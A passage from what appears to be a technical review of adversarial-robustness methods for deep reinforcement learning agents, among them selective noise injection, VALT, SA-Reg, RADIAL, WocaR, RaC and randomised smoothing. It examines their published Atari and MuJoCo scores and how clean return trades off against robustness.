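| clean | clean | ordinary DQN, PPO or SAC | nothing (this is the plain agent) |
| noisy | clean | the agent acts on perturbed observations but learns from the true ones | the effect of different data |
| clean | noisy | robust regularisation | the effect of a different loss |
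| noisy | noisy | ATLA | both effects and any interaction between them |

The last row is hard to interpret without the two above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain agent has a clean return of 3,000, noisy data alone lower it to 2,800, and a noisy update alone lowers it to 2,000. If the two drops add up, the agent with both kinds of noise should reach 1,800. A result of 2,700 would mean that they largely cancel, perhaps because the noisy update prepares the agent for the situations in the noisy data. A result of 500 would mean that each kind of noise makes the other more harmful.

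Even four runs don't fully separate the effects, because a noisy update also changes the policy, which changes the data collected later. Training both learners on the same fixed set of recorded data would prevent this, but in the studies below each agent collects its own.

### Selective noise injection

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) is about training agents to perform well in situations they haven't met before. No adversary attacks the agents, and the noise is random and acts inside the network, so the results concern generalisation, not robust return. But they show clearly how noise can interfere with learning.

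One source of noise studied is dropout, which sets each output of a layer to zero with a fixed probability. Another is the information bottleneck, which adds noise to the network's internal summary of the state and penalises the amount of information that gets through. In image classification, such noise discourages a network from relying on accidental details without changing the training images. In reinforcement learning, it also affects the agent's actions and therefore the data it collects.

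For each step of experience, a policy-gradient method such as PPO computes roughly

gradient = [π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] · (gradient of log π(a | s)) · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

where π_old is the policy that collected the data. Noise can do harm in three places here. It can make π_old take a bad action that ends the episode early, so the agent never sees the rewards that would have followed. It makes the ratio of the two policies vary, because each policy has its own noise. And it makes the value estimates V vary, which adds further randomness to the gradient.

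For example, suppose an action has probability 0.6 without noise, and noise changes this to 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. Before the first update, the two policies have the same weights, so the ratio should be 1. With separate noise draws, the ratio equals 1 only half of the time. It is 1.4 a quarter of the time and 0.71 a quarter of the time. Half of the samples therefore start outside PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, where clipping may cancel their effect.

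Selective noise injection switches the noise off during data collection and in V. It then combines two gradients computed from the same data:

gradient = λ · (gradient with the noise off) + (1 − λ) · (gradient with the noise on in π only)

In the example, the ratio is exactly 1 in the first term and either 0.83 or 1.17 in the second, so no sample starts outside the limits. The second term keeps the regularising effect because it favours policies that choose good actions even when the network is noisy. With λ at 0.5, the data is clean and the update is partly noisy, and with λ at 1, both are clean.

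Dropout is an exception. Igl and colleagues got better results by drawing one dropout pattern and keeping it fixed while collecting a batch and learning from it than by switching dropout off. The noise still affects behaviour, but it no longer makes the policy that collects the data differ from the policy being trained.

One of the method's two test benchmarks is Multiroom, where the agent crosses up to three rooms and opens the doors between them to reach a goal. Every episode has a new random layout. Across 30 training runs, the agent with both the bottleneck and selective injection solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. The other fully trained agents solved fewer than 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts.

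Those percentages combine the effects of two changes, the bottleneck and the selective injection. Selective injection slightly lowered the bottleneck agent's performance with one room and raised it with more. Noise probably helps exploration in easy tasks, where the agent can reach a nearby goal by chance, but hurts it in harder tasks that require a long sequence of correct moves.

Agents trained on 500 levels of Coinrun, a platform game, and then played new ones. The baseline already used two regularisers that add no noise to the network, and adding dropout or batch normalisation (another source of noise) lowered its score. Selective injection reduced the harm from dropout but did not eliminate it. The bottleneck with selective injection beat the baseline, and it did better with λ at 0.5 than at 1. Both settings collect data without noise, so this suggests that some noise in the update was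 useful.

Igl and colleagues also measured how much the updated policy differed from the one that collected the data. The difference was smaller with the noise off, and much larger for dropout than for the bottleneck, which supports their account of the ratio. But the Coinrun results come from only three training runs per agent. Selective injection changes the behaviour, the ratio and the value estimates together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from poor data.

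### VALT: an adversary without its own episodes

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, tested a similar separation under attack. Their method, VALT (virtual alternative training), develops their 2024 approach and also builds on SAC. Since the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, the agent's own Q-function already contains the adversary's values:

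adversary's value of showing ŝ in state s = −(expected Q(s, a), with a drawn from π(a | ŝ))

Suppose that in some state Q is 10 for stepping forward and 4 for stepping sideways. If the agent normally steps forward, leaving the observation unchanged is worth −10 to the adversary. A perturbation that makes the agent step sideways half the time is worth −7, so the adversary prefers it. These values can be calculated from Q without running any episodes. Q must also account for attacks at later steps, so VALT includes the attack in the learning target. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges for a fixed policy.

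The calculation is only as accurate as the value of 4 for stepping sideways, and an agent that never steps sideways has no data about that move. VALT can therefore also let an adversary disturb the behaviour policy. This adds no environment steps, since the agent would have taken those steps anyway.

VALT has two versions. VALT-EPS keeps the 2024 mix of uniform noise and PGD perturbations, with two PGD steps instead of five. VALT-SOFT trains a second network on replayed experience to produce harmful perturbations. The table lists each training run's length in environment steps, including any steps the adversary used.

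| Task | SAC and VALT | SAC agent with a PPO adversary | PPO | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 6 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Hopper | 0.5 million | 5.5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Walker2d | 1.5 million | 6.5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Ant | 3 million | 13 million | 10 million | 20 million |

Most of VALT's saving in steps over ATLA comes from SAC, which uses the same number of steps as VALT when trained without a defence. Comparing VALT with a SAC agent trained against a PPO adversary isolates VALT's own saving better. That adversary learns from its own episodes, which adds 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant. These figures are run lengths, not the steps needed to reach a common return. On HalfCheetah, VALT takes about 10 hours of computing time, compared with 4.2 for SAC alone and 13.5 for SAC with a PPO adversary.

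### How often the adversary acts during data collection

The most informative experiment varies the share of experience that VALT-SOFT collects under attack while keeping the adversary in the update throughout. Nakanishi and colleagues ran it on HalfCheetah and Ant with a perturbation budget b of 0.15. Robust return is the lowest average return across eight attacks, including learned ones.

| Task | Training | Experience collected under attack | Clean return | Robust return |
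|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | plain SAC | none | 10,985 | −51 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-SOFT | none | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-SOFT | half | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-SOFT | all | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| Ant | plain SAC | none | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| Ant | VALT-SOFT with SA regulariser | none | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant | VALT-SOFT with SA regulariser | half | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Ant | VALT-SOFT with SA regulariser | all | 6,069 | 2,908 |
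| Ant | VALT-SOFT with SA regulariser | all, attack strengthened gradually | 6,420 | 3,022 |

On HalfCheetah, each increase in attacked experience lowers clean return and raises robust return. Putting the adversary only in the update lowers clean return by 1,902 points, and also attacking all of the data collection lowers it by another 2,983. The attacked data account for about 61% of the total loss in clean return and about 60% of the gain in robust return. These shares might change if the adversary attacked data collection first and the update second, but nobody tried that order.

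Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that without attacks during data collection, the replay memory holds only favourable states. The update then accounts for a single perturbed action from a state in which the robot is running well, but there is no data on where several perturbed actions in a row would lead. The agent therefore learns to run fast from good positions but doesn't learn to recover from bad ones.

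If that is right, the attacked agent loses clean return on HalfCheetah because it spends part of its limited training on situations that don't arise without an attack, not because it explores too little. It may well see a wider variety of states than an unattacked one. But the experiment didn't count the states each agent visited, so this explanation remains a guess.

On Ant, by contrast, attacked data raised robust return from 40 to nearly 3,000 and had no clear effect on clean return. Without attacked data, the regulariser and the adversary in the update provided very little protection.

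On Ant, the harm appears in the reliability of training instead. When the agent collected all its experience under a full-strength attack, three of eight training runs got stuck at a poor policy, compared with the usual two. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute this to the early stage of training, when the agent faces a strong adversary before it has learned to walk. The table doesn't show these failures because it reports the run with the median score, which can be high even when three of eight runs fail.

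Learning was stable in all eight runs that strengthened the attack gradually over the first 2.7 million steps, while three of the eight runs without this schedule failed. This is promising but not conclusive, because even if the schedule made no difference, all three failures would occur in the group without it one time in ten.

*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a similar schedule for generalisation, gradually increasing the noise in the information bottleneck so that the part of the network that picks actions keeps receiving useful gradients. A CartPole agent trained this way coped with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those it had trained on. The effect of noise may therefore depend on when it is added during training as well as where it enters.

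### When one half of the update ignores the adversary

SAC updates a Q-function and a policy, and VALT puts the adversary in both updates. In experiments on Ant without the regulariser, Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary from one update at a time.

Removing the adversary from the policy update cut clean return from 6,251 to 3 for VALT-EPS and from 3,293 to 993 for VALT-SOFT. The VALT paper suggests that predicted returns became more and more pessimistic because the Q-function still accounted for harmful perturbations that the policy never learned to handle. The same mismatch could explain why the paper's SAC version of WocaR, which also left the adversary out of the policy update, collapsed on all four tasks.

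These collapses show that noise in the update can destroy clean return, but the amount of noise isn't the main factor, since the full version of VALT has more noise in its update than the version that collapsed. The problem seems to come from estimating values for one situation and training the policy for another.

### Leaving training untouched

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds its defence only after training is over. It uses MBPO, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment as well as a policy and a value function. Because training is unchanged, the defence uses no extra environment steps and can't affect exploration. It protects against changed dynamics, such as a heavier torso or more friction, but not against altered observations.

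At each test step, the agent plans by using its learned model to simulate variations of the action its policy suggests. After each simulated step, PGD searches within a small radius of the predicted state for a state with a lower value, and the simulation continues from that state. The agent then takes the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions. MBPO trains several models, and the simulation stops when their predictions differ too much.

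The method reduced the damage from changed dynamics on Hopper and Reacher, the only two tasks tested. On Reacher, part of the benefit came from planning, since planning without the pessimistic search also helped. On Hopper, often only the pessimistic search helped.

The method mainly gives up knowledge of bad situations. The value function describes returns when nothing goes wrong, because the agent trained only for that case. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee for plans longer than one step. The model is also reliable only near states that ordinary training visited, and this limitation is the obstacle in Lu and colleagues' proof. Without the rule that stops the simulation when the models disagree, the defended agent did worse than plain MBPO on Reacher.

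The planner can also lower clean return. Herremans and colleagues tuned the search radius by increasing it until performance in the unchanged environment collapsed, then made the stopping rule stricter to recover the lost performance. The advantage over a robustly trained agent is that the user can choose the radius after training, or switch the planner off to restore the original agent.

Planning takes a lot of computing time. One decision on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics card, while a Hopper step represents 0.008 seconds of simulated time. Those timings are for 20-step plans, but the settings listed for Hopper use 40-step plans. A decision on Reacher, with 5-step plans, took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds.

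### The weight of the regulariser

Most of the VALT agents also train with the SA regulariser, whose weight varies widely. VALT-SOFT uses a weight of 1 on HalfCheetah, 3 on Hopper and 30 on Ant, and no regulariser on Walker2d. The comparison agent with only the regulariser uses 300 on HalfCheetah and Hopper, 30 on Ant and 10 on Walker2d. Nakanishi and colleagues tried VALT with and without the regulariser on each task and kept the version with the higher robust return.

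The regulariser can change the apparent effect of moving the adversary. The table shows the effect on Ant of removing the adversary from the half of the update that trains the Q-function, with the regulariser's weight set to either zero or 30.

| Version | Adversary in the Q-function's half: clean / robust | Adversary removed from it: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| VALT-EPS, no regulariser | 6,251 / 741 | 6,318 / 1,128 |
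| VALT-EPS, regulariser | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,204 / 1,155 |
| VALT-SOFT, no regulariser | 3,293 / 74 | 4,917 / 157 |
| VALT-SOFT, regulariser | 6,719 / 2,757 | 6,590 / 1,398 |

Removing the adversary raised both clean and robust return when the regulariser was absent, but lowered both when it was present. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between test episodes, but two are large. VALT-SOFT gained 1,624 points of clean return without the regulariser and lost 1,359 points of robust return with it. Taken alone, the results without the regulariser favour computing the learning target from clean observations, as S-DQN (a defence based on randomised smoothing) does, but the results with the regulariser count against doing so.

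This also complicates the contrast between HalfCheetah and Ant. Attacked data lowered clean return on HalfCheetah but not on Ant, and the HalfCheetah agents had no regulariser, while the Ant agents all had one with a weight of 30. The effect of attacked data may differ between the tasks, or the regulariser may have protected the Ant agents. Varying the share of attacked experience on Ant without the regulariser would help to distinguish these explanations, but the only Ant result without it is for a share of one half, where VALT-SOFT had a clean return of 3,293.

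The comparisons within each task are sounder, because the regulariser stays the same. However, each figure comes from 20 test episodes of a single trained agent, the median of eight. The HalfCheetah trend is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large and consistent across three settings, but the difference between 2,757 and 2,908 on Ant could easily be.

Neither Igl and colleagues' experiments nor the VALT experiments combine noisy data with a clean update. For VALT, this would mean letting the adversary disturb the behaviour policy and then training on the resulting data with ordinary SAC. If clean return on HalfCheetah still fell by about 3,000 points, the attacked data alone would explain VALT's loss. If it hardly fell, the loss would come from combining attacked data with an update that expects attacks.

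## Published scores of agents trained with robust regularisation

Most methods of robust regularisation, which puts the attack only in the learning update, minimise

ordinary loss + λ × robustness term

where λ is a number that the researcher chooses before training. With λ at zero, the agent trains as usual. Raising λ puts more weight on resisting perturbations and less on clean return. The adversary uses no environment steps, so any cost in samples has to come from slower learning or from extra training.

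### What the robustness term penalises

The SA regulariser, or SA-Reg, penalises the largest change in the policy that a perturbation within the budget b can cause. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues measure the change by the KL divergence, which compares the action probabilities before and after the perturbation. In the one-step example used for Advis, where the good action is worth 10 and the bad one −10, the worst perturbation changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty for this state is

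0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

and the agent's expected return is 8 without an attack and 2 with one. A steadier policy might have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which the worst perturbation changes only to 0.75 and 0.25. Its penalty is 0.007, and its return is 6 without an attack and 5 with one. If training maximises return minus λ times the penalty, it favours the first policy when λ is below about 9.1 and the second when λ is above that.

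If both actions were worth 10, the attack would do no harm, but the penalty would still be 0.226. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) raises a related objection to the DQN version of SA-Reg, which requires the preferred action's Q-value to exceed every other action's by a fixed margin under any perturbation. When two actions are almost equally good, the network can meet this requirement only by exaggerating the difference between them. In an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values.

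RADIAL-DQN scales its penalty by the difference in Q-value between the preferred action and the alternative. If the preferred action has a Q-value of 10 and another has 4, it requires a margin of 3, half the difference, and multiplies any shortfall by 6. If the other action has a Q-value of 9.9, the margin is 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.1. The PPO version minimises an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack. It computes this bound by giving good actions the lowest probability any perturbation could produce and bad actions the highest. RADIAL finds these limits by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. For example, an input between 0.4 and 0.6 with a weight of 2 contributes between 0.8 and 1.2. The resulting limits hold for every attack within the budget, but they may be wider than any real attack could reach.

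Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced WocaR in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). WocaR learns a second Q-function that estimates returns under attack, and training favours actions to which it assigns a high value. The target for this Q-function is r plus γ times the lowest such value among the actions an attacker could make the agent take in the next state. If that state has two actions with worst-case values of 7 and 3, the target uses 3 when some perturbation within the budget would make the agent take the second action, and 7 otherwise. WocaR can calculate this target from ordinary experience, provided the agent has tried the second action often enough to estimate its value accurately.

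### Atari scores

Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL-DQN with SA-DQN and an undefended DQN on four games. They attacked every frame with ten-step PGD at b = 1/255. Each cell gives clean return and then robust return, averaged over 20 test episodes.

| Game | Undefended DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.2 / 33.4 |
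| BankHeist | 1,326 / 30 | 1,238 / 1,237 | 1,350 / 1,350 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 45,870 / 44,300 | 44,495 / 44,445 |

Zhang and colleagues' own scores for SA-DQN are within 3% of these. SA-DQN's clean return is about 12% below the undefended agent's in Freeway and 7% below in BankHeist. RADIAL-DQN loses 2% in Freeway and nothing in the other games. The differences in clean return in RoadRunner are all smaller than 1.5 standard errors, so they could easily be noise. The table also can't show how much the results vary between training runs.

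CAR-DQN, Li and colleagues' method for keeping the largest error small, shows no loss of clean return either. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), the conference version of their work, reports a BankHeist score of 1,350 without an attack and 1,348 with one. Li and colleagues argue that robustness need not lower clean return, and the Atari scores at this small budget mostly support that claim.

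Larger budgets separate the methods better. The next table gives returns in RoadRunner under PGD.

| Method | No attack | b = 1/255 | b = 3/255 | b = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

CAR-DQN's clean return is 11% higher than RADIAL-DQN's, but RADIAL-DQN does much better at the two larger budgets. Comparing them only at 1/255 would make CAR-DQN look better in every respect. The CAR-DQN scores come from a different paper, so small differences mean little.

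The robust returns also depend on the attack. Oikarinen and colleagues computed a more pessimistic score by making the agent take, at every step, the worst action that the bounds on the network's outputs can't rule out. In RoadRunner, with a perturbation limit of 1/255, RADIAL-DQN still scored 45,770, but SA-DQN scored zero. A real perturbation may not be able to cause some of those actions, so SA-DQN's true worst case probably lies between zero and 44,300. Sun, Gao and Weng have since re-evaluated several of these agents.

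### Score ceilings and policies that ignore the screen

Pong is a poor test of whether a defence lowers clean return. The undefended agent already reaches the maximum score of 21, but an agent that plays less well also scores 21 if it still wins every point, as does one that took five times as many steps to learn. In Freeway, the agent earns a point for each road crossing within a time limit, and the best agents score about 34. The undefended DQN already scores about that much, so a defence can barely raise the score, and a slight loss of skill may lower it by less than a point. InvertedPendulum, a MuJoCo task, also has a maximum score, 1,000, which Zhang and colleagues' DDPG agents reached with and without SA-Reg.

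SA-DQN's drop to 30 in Freeway therefore matters more than its size suggests. The agent scored exactly 30 in all of Zhang and colleagues' test episodes, with or without an attack, and its output limits guarantee that no perturbation of 1/255 could change its actions. An agent can become that stable by responding less to what is on the screen. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the guaranteed limits with a PGD search, which can miss the worst perturbation, clean return rose to 33.9 and robust return fell to 23.7.

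Oikarinen and colleagues produced more extreme cases by varying RADIAL-DQN's margin, which is normally half the difference between two Q-values. With the margin set to three quarters of the difference, the agent scored 896 in BankHeist and 4,870 in RoadRunner, and neither score changed at any budget from zero to 5/255. The unchanged scores suggest that the agent had collapsed to some simple policy, which would resemble the safe policy in the two-state example.

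A weaker defence doesn't always raise clean return, however. With the margin reduced to a quarter of the difference, the RoadRunner score fell from 44,495 to 20,385 without an attack and from 44,445 to 15,135 with one. A trade-off between clean return and robustness doesn't explain that result, since both got worse.

### What fine-tuning hides

RADIAL-DQN had more training than the other agents in the Atari comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues took the undefended DQN that Zhang and colleagues had trained for 6 million steps and released, and trained it for another 4.5 million steps with the robust loss. This made 10.5 million steps in total, 75% more than the undefended agent received. Zhang and colleagues gave DQN and SA-DQN the same amount of training. A fair baseline for RADIAL-DQN would be the undefended DQN after another 4.5 million ordinary steps, which might score higher than the DQN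 in the table.

The order is reversed for computing time: RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours, including the ordinary training, and SA-DQN took 35. A defence described as "more efficient" than another may therefore take fewer hours but more environment steps.

Fine-tuning also makes it hard to detect any harm to exploration. The agent had already found the rewards and learned to collect them before the robust loss was added, so its final score can't show whether it would have found them if trained with that loss from the start.

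Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments on ProcGen, a benchmark whose games generate new levels automatically, are fairer in this respect. Every PPO agent trained from scratch for 25 million steps on 200 levels. The RADIAL agents trained normally for the first 2.5 million steps, and then the perturbation budget rose gradually to 1/255. Each cell gives the undefended agent's return followed by the RADIAL agent's.

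| Game | Training levels, no attack | New levels, no attack | New levels, b = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.20 / 28.03 | 26.09 / 26.08 | 8.51 / 25.81 |
| Coinrun | 8.31 / 7.12 | 6.65 / 6.66 | 3.36 / 6.67 |
| Jumper | 8.69 / 6.59 | 4.22 / 3.85 | 3.15 / 3.59 |

On the training levels, RADIAL lowered clean return by 7%, 14% and 24% in the three games. On new levels, it made no difference in two games and lowered clean return by 9% in Jumper, where the gap is less than two standard errors. Much of the return lost on the training levels therefore seems to have come from overfitting to those levels. Atari and MuJoCo studies usually train and test an agent on the same task, so their scores may overstate how much a defence lowers return in situations the agent hasn't seen.

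### MuJoCo scores

Zhang and colleagues added SA-Reg to PPO and kept PPO's other settings, which another group had tuned. They chose the regulariser's weight from six values. Robust return is the return under the strongest of five attacks. Each cell again gives clean return first.

| Task | Budget b | Training steps | PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2 million | 3,168 / 734 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
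| Walker2d | 0.05 | 2 million | 4,620 / 914 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 10 million | 5,271 / 884 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

SA-PPO had a higher clean return than PPO in two tasks and a slightly lower one in the third. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per task and found a consistent improvement on Humanoid, which has 376 inputs. Adversarial training did far worse. PPO's clean return in Hopper fell to 174 when they attacked the agent during half of its training steps.

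They also tested SA-Reg with DDPG and reported the agent with the median robust return out of 11 training runs. Clean return rose from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant and from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d, but it fell by 5% on Hopper and by about 20% on Reacher. DDPG's Walker2d baseline is weak, since PPO reached 4,620 there without any defence. SA-Reg may have helped mainly by making an unreliable algorithm learn more steadily. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a similar result from Shen and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a smoothness penalty raised both clean and robust return for DDPG and for TRPO, a forerunner of PPO.

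Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents for 4.096 million steps, of which RADIAL spent the first 1.024 million on ordinary training.

| Task | Budget b | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.075 | 3,635 / 1,283 | 3,776 / 3,264 | 5,252 / 4,475 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,741 / 1,524 | 3,585 / 3,165 | 3,738 / 3,252 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,566 / 1,484 | 4,175 / 4,173 | 4,724 / 4,009 |

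In this table, RADIAL-PPO's clean return on Walker2d is 44% above the undefended agent's. It is only 14% above that of Zhang and colleagues' undefended agent, which trained for half as many steps. The apparent benefit of a defence can therefore depend heavily on how well the baseline was trained.

The robust returns here are probably too high, because the attack searches for the perturbation that changes the policy most rather than the one that lowers return most. SA-Reg trains agents to minimise that same change in policy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Hopper, SA-PPO's return was 3,443 under this attack but only 1,236 under one that used a learned value function to find harmful actions.

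HalfCheetah is again the task where robust training lowers clean return the most. SA-Reg lowered it by 25% and RADIAL by 15%, and Nakanishi and colleagues saw a 41% drop there with SAC. Under attacks at half the budget, the undefended agent also kept a return of 5,179, more than either defended agent, so someone who expected only attacks of this kind and size would have done better without a defence.

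### One bound for three penalties

Researchers had often found that adding SA-Reg to another defence improves it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. For each of the three methods, they prove a bound of the form

clean return − robust return ≤ the method's own term + constant × average policy change

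where the average policy change is what SA-Reg penalises. SA-Reg has no other term. RADIAL's own term estimates how much worse the agent's actions become under attack, and WocaR's uses the worst-case values.

The proof also corrects the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound from 19,802 to 20,000, for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1. More usefully, the new bound averages the policy change over the states the agent visits instead of taking the largest change at any state.

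The bound for WocaR supports the method less than it appears to. By a standard identity, which Andam and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs, WocaR's term equals minus the gap between clean and robust return. The bound then reads

gap ≤ −gap + 2 × (the SA-Reg bound)

which is just the SA-Reg bound rearranged. It gives a reason to use SA-Reg, but it doesn't show that WocaR's term narrows the gap.

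Their experiments fit this reading. They used the same number of training steps, random seeds and attackers as in their tests of Advis. WocaR alone had almost no robust return on two of the three tasks. The RaC methods in the table adjust λ during training.

| Method | HalfCheetah, b = 0.15 | Hopper, b = 0.075 | Walker2d, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
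| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

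Adding SA-Reg to RADIAL or WocaR raised robust return in all six cases. With WocaR, it also lowered clean return every time, by 5% to 25%. With RADIAL, it lowered clean return on Hopper but raised it considerably on the other two tasks. The table has no undefended PPO agent, so it can't show how much any of these defences reduces clean return compared with no defence.

### Adjusting λ during training

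The RaC methods ("robustness as a constraint") maximise clean return subject to a requirement on robust return. For RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the user sets the largest acceptable gap as a share of clean return, such as 20%. After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates the gap from the bound and updates

new λ = old λ + step size × (estimated gap − acceptable gap)

keeping λ at or above zero. A gap that is too large raises λ, and a small one lowers it. RaC-Mono instead requires that robust return never fall from one update to the next.

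The two-state example from the proofs shows what an adjustable λ can achieve. If the agent follows the nominal policy with probability q and the safe policy otherwise, its clean return is 6 + 4q and its robust return is 6 − 6q. Training with a fixed λ maximises the clean return plus λ times the robust return. The best q is then 1 if λ is below 2/3 and 0 if λ is above it, so a fixed λ almost always leads to one extreme. Requiring a robust return of at least 3 instead selects q = 0.5, a compromise with a clean return of 8. A constraint can only rule out policies, though, so it can't remove a trade-off inherent in the problem. The clean return is still below the nominal policy's 10, and a stricter requirement would lower it further.

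On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA beats SA-Reg on both clean and robust return. On Walker2d, its clean return is 366 points lower but its robust return is 3,465 points higher, a trade-off most users would accept. On Hopper, it does worse on both. Adjusting λ often improved the balance between the two, but in every task the agent with the highest robust return has a clean return below the highest listed, by 16% on HalfCheetah, 26% on Hopper and 13% on Walker2d.

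Part of the improvement may come from a wider search. Andam and colleagues tried four values of λ for SA-Reg. For the RaC methods, they tried several step sizes, four upper limits on λ and three values of the acceptable gap. They then reported the agents that did best under attack. The RaC approach replaces one setting with several, which interact in ways that are hard to predict. Tightening the acceptable gap for RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah from 20% to 10% cut its return under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888.

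It is also unclear how much λ adapts in practice. With γ at 0.99 and an acceptable gap of 20%, the SA-Reg bound is satisfied only when the average policy change is below about 0.1 percentage points. If the change is rarely that small, λ will rise to its upper limit and stay there, much like a fixed λ with a gradual start. RaC also rescales the robustness gradient to match the size of the return gradient, and this alone could make λ easier to set. An experiment with the rescaling and a fixed λ would separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of adapting λ.

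Andam and colleagues' other method, Advis, reached almost the same balance as RaC-Radial on Hopper. The two papers list identical scores for SA-Reg, so the comparison is reasonably direct. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the best RaC agents beat Advis on both measures.

None of this required extra environment steps. RaC-SA took 19 minutes longer to train than SA-Reg, which took 2.2 hours. The RaC agents also trained with the full budget from the first step, while the budget for agents with a fixed λ rose gradually over the first three quarters of training. All three RaC methods still learned all three tasks. This is some evidence that a regulariser need not block early learning, but it doesn't show whether the agents learned more slowly, because there is no learning curve from an undefended agent for comparison.

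## Experiments that add random noise at test time

Robust regularisation changes how an agent trains, but randomised smoothing can be added after training. At each step, the agent processes many noisy copies of the observation and combines the resulting decisions. An agent trained without noise may handle these copies badly, though, and training it with noise raises the same questions about sample efficiency and exploration.

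### How a vote over noisy copies gives a guarantee

Randomised smoothing comes from image classification. In the version for game-playing agents, the algorithm copies the current observation many times and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input of every copy. The network picks an action for each copy, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. When an attacker changes the observation slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps with the old one, so the vote shares can't change much, even if the network is very sensitive to small changes in its input.

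Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give the resulting guarantee as a certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the leading action and the runner-up. The inverse-normal function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.128. No perturbation smaller than R can change the winning action.

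The proof relies on the fact that if an attacker moves the observation by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of any action's vote share changes by at most d/σ. The smallest d at which the two actions could tie is 0.128, where the leader's value can fall from 1.28 to 0 and the runner-up's can rise from −1.28 to 0.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes (the ℓ2 norm), whereas the budget b usually limits the change to each input separately. An attacker who changes every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by b moves the frame a distance of 84b. A radius of 0.128 therefore covers such attacks only up to b ≈ 0.0015, which is less than half a grey level. For a stack of four frames, the limit is half that.

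The agent also has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of copies. With 100 copies, Sun and colleagues subtract 0.122 from the leader's share and add it to the runner-up's to allow for sampling error. This correction shrinks the radius in the example from 0.128 to 0.076, and even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.116.

CROP, the framework Wu, Li and colleagues used to compare nine training methods, averages Q-values over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Its radius depends on the range of values the Q-network can produce. Suppose two actions have average values of 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1 and 100 copies. The radius is 0.007 if Q-values can run from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they can run only from −3.5 to 3.5. CROP estimates the range from sampled episodes, so it may overstate the radius if the network can produce values outside that range. Counting votes avoids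 this problem because votes always lie between 0 and 1.

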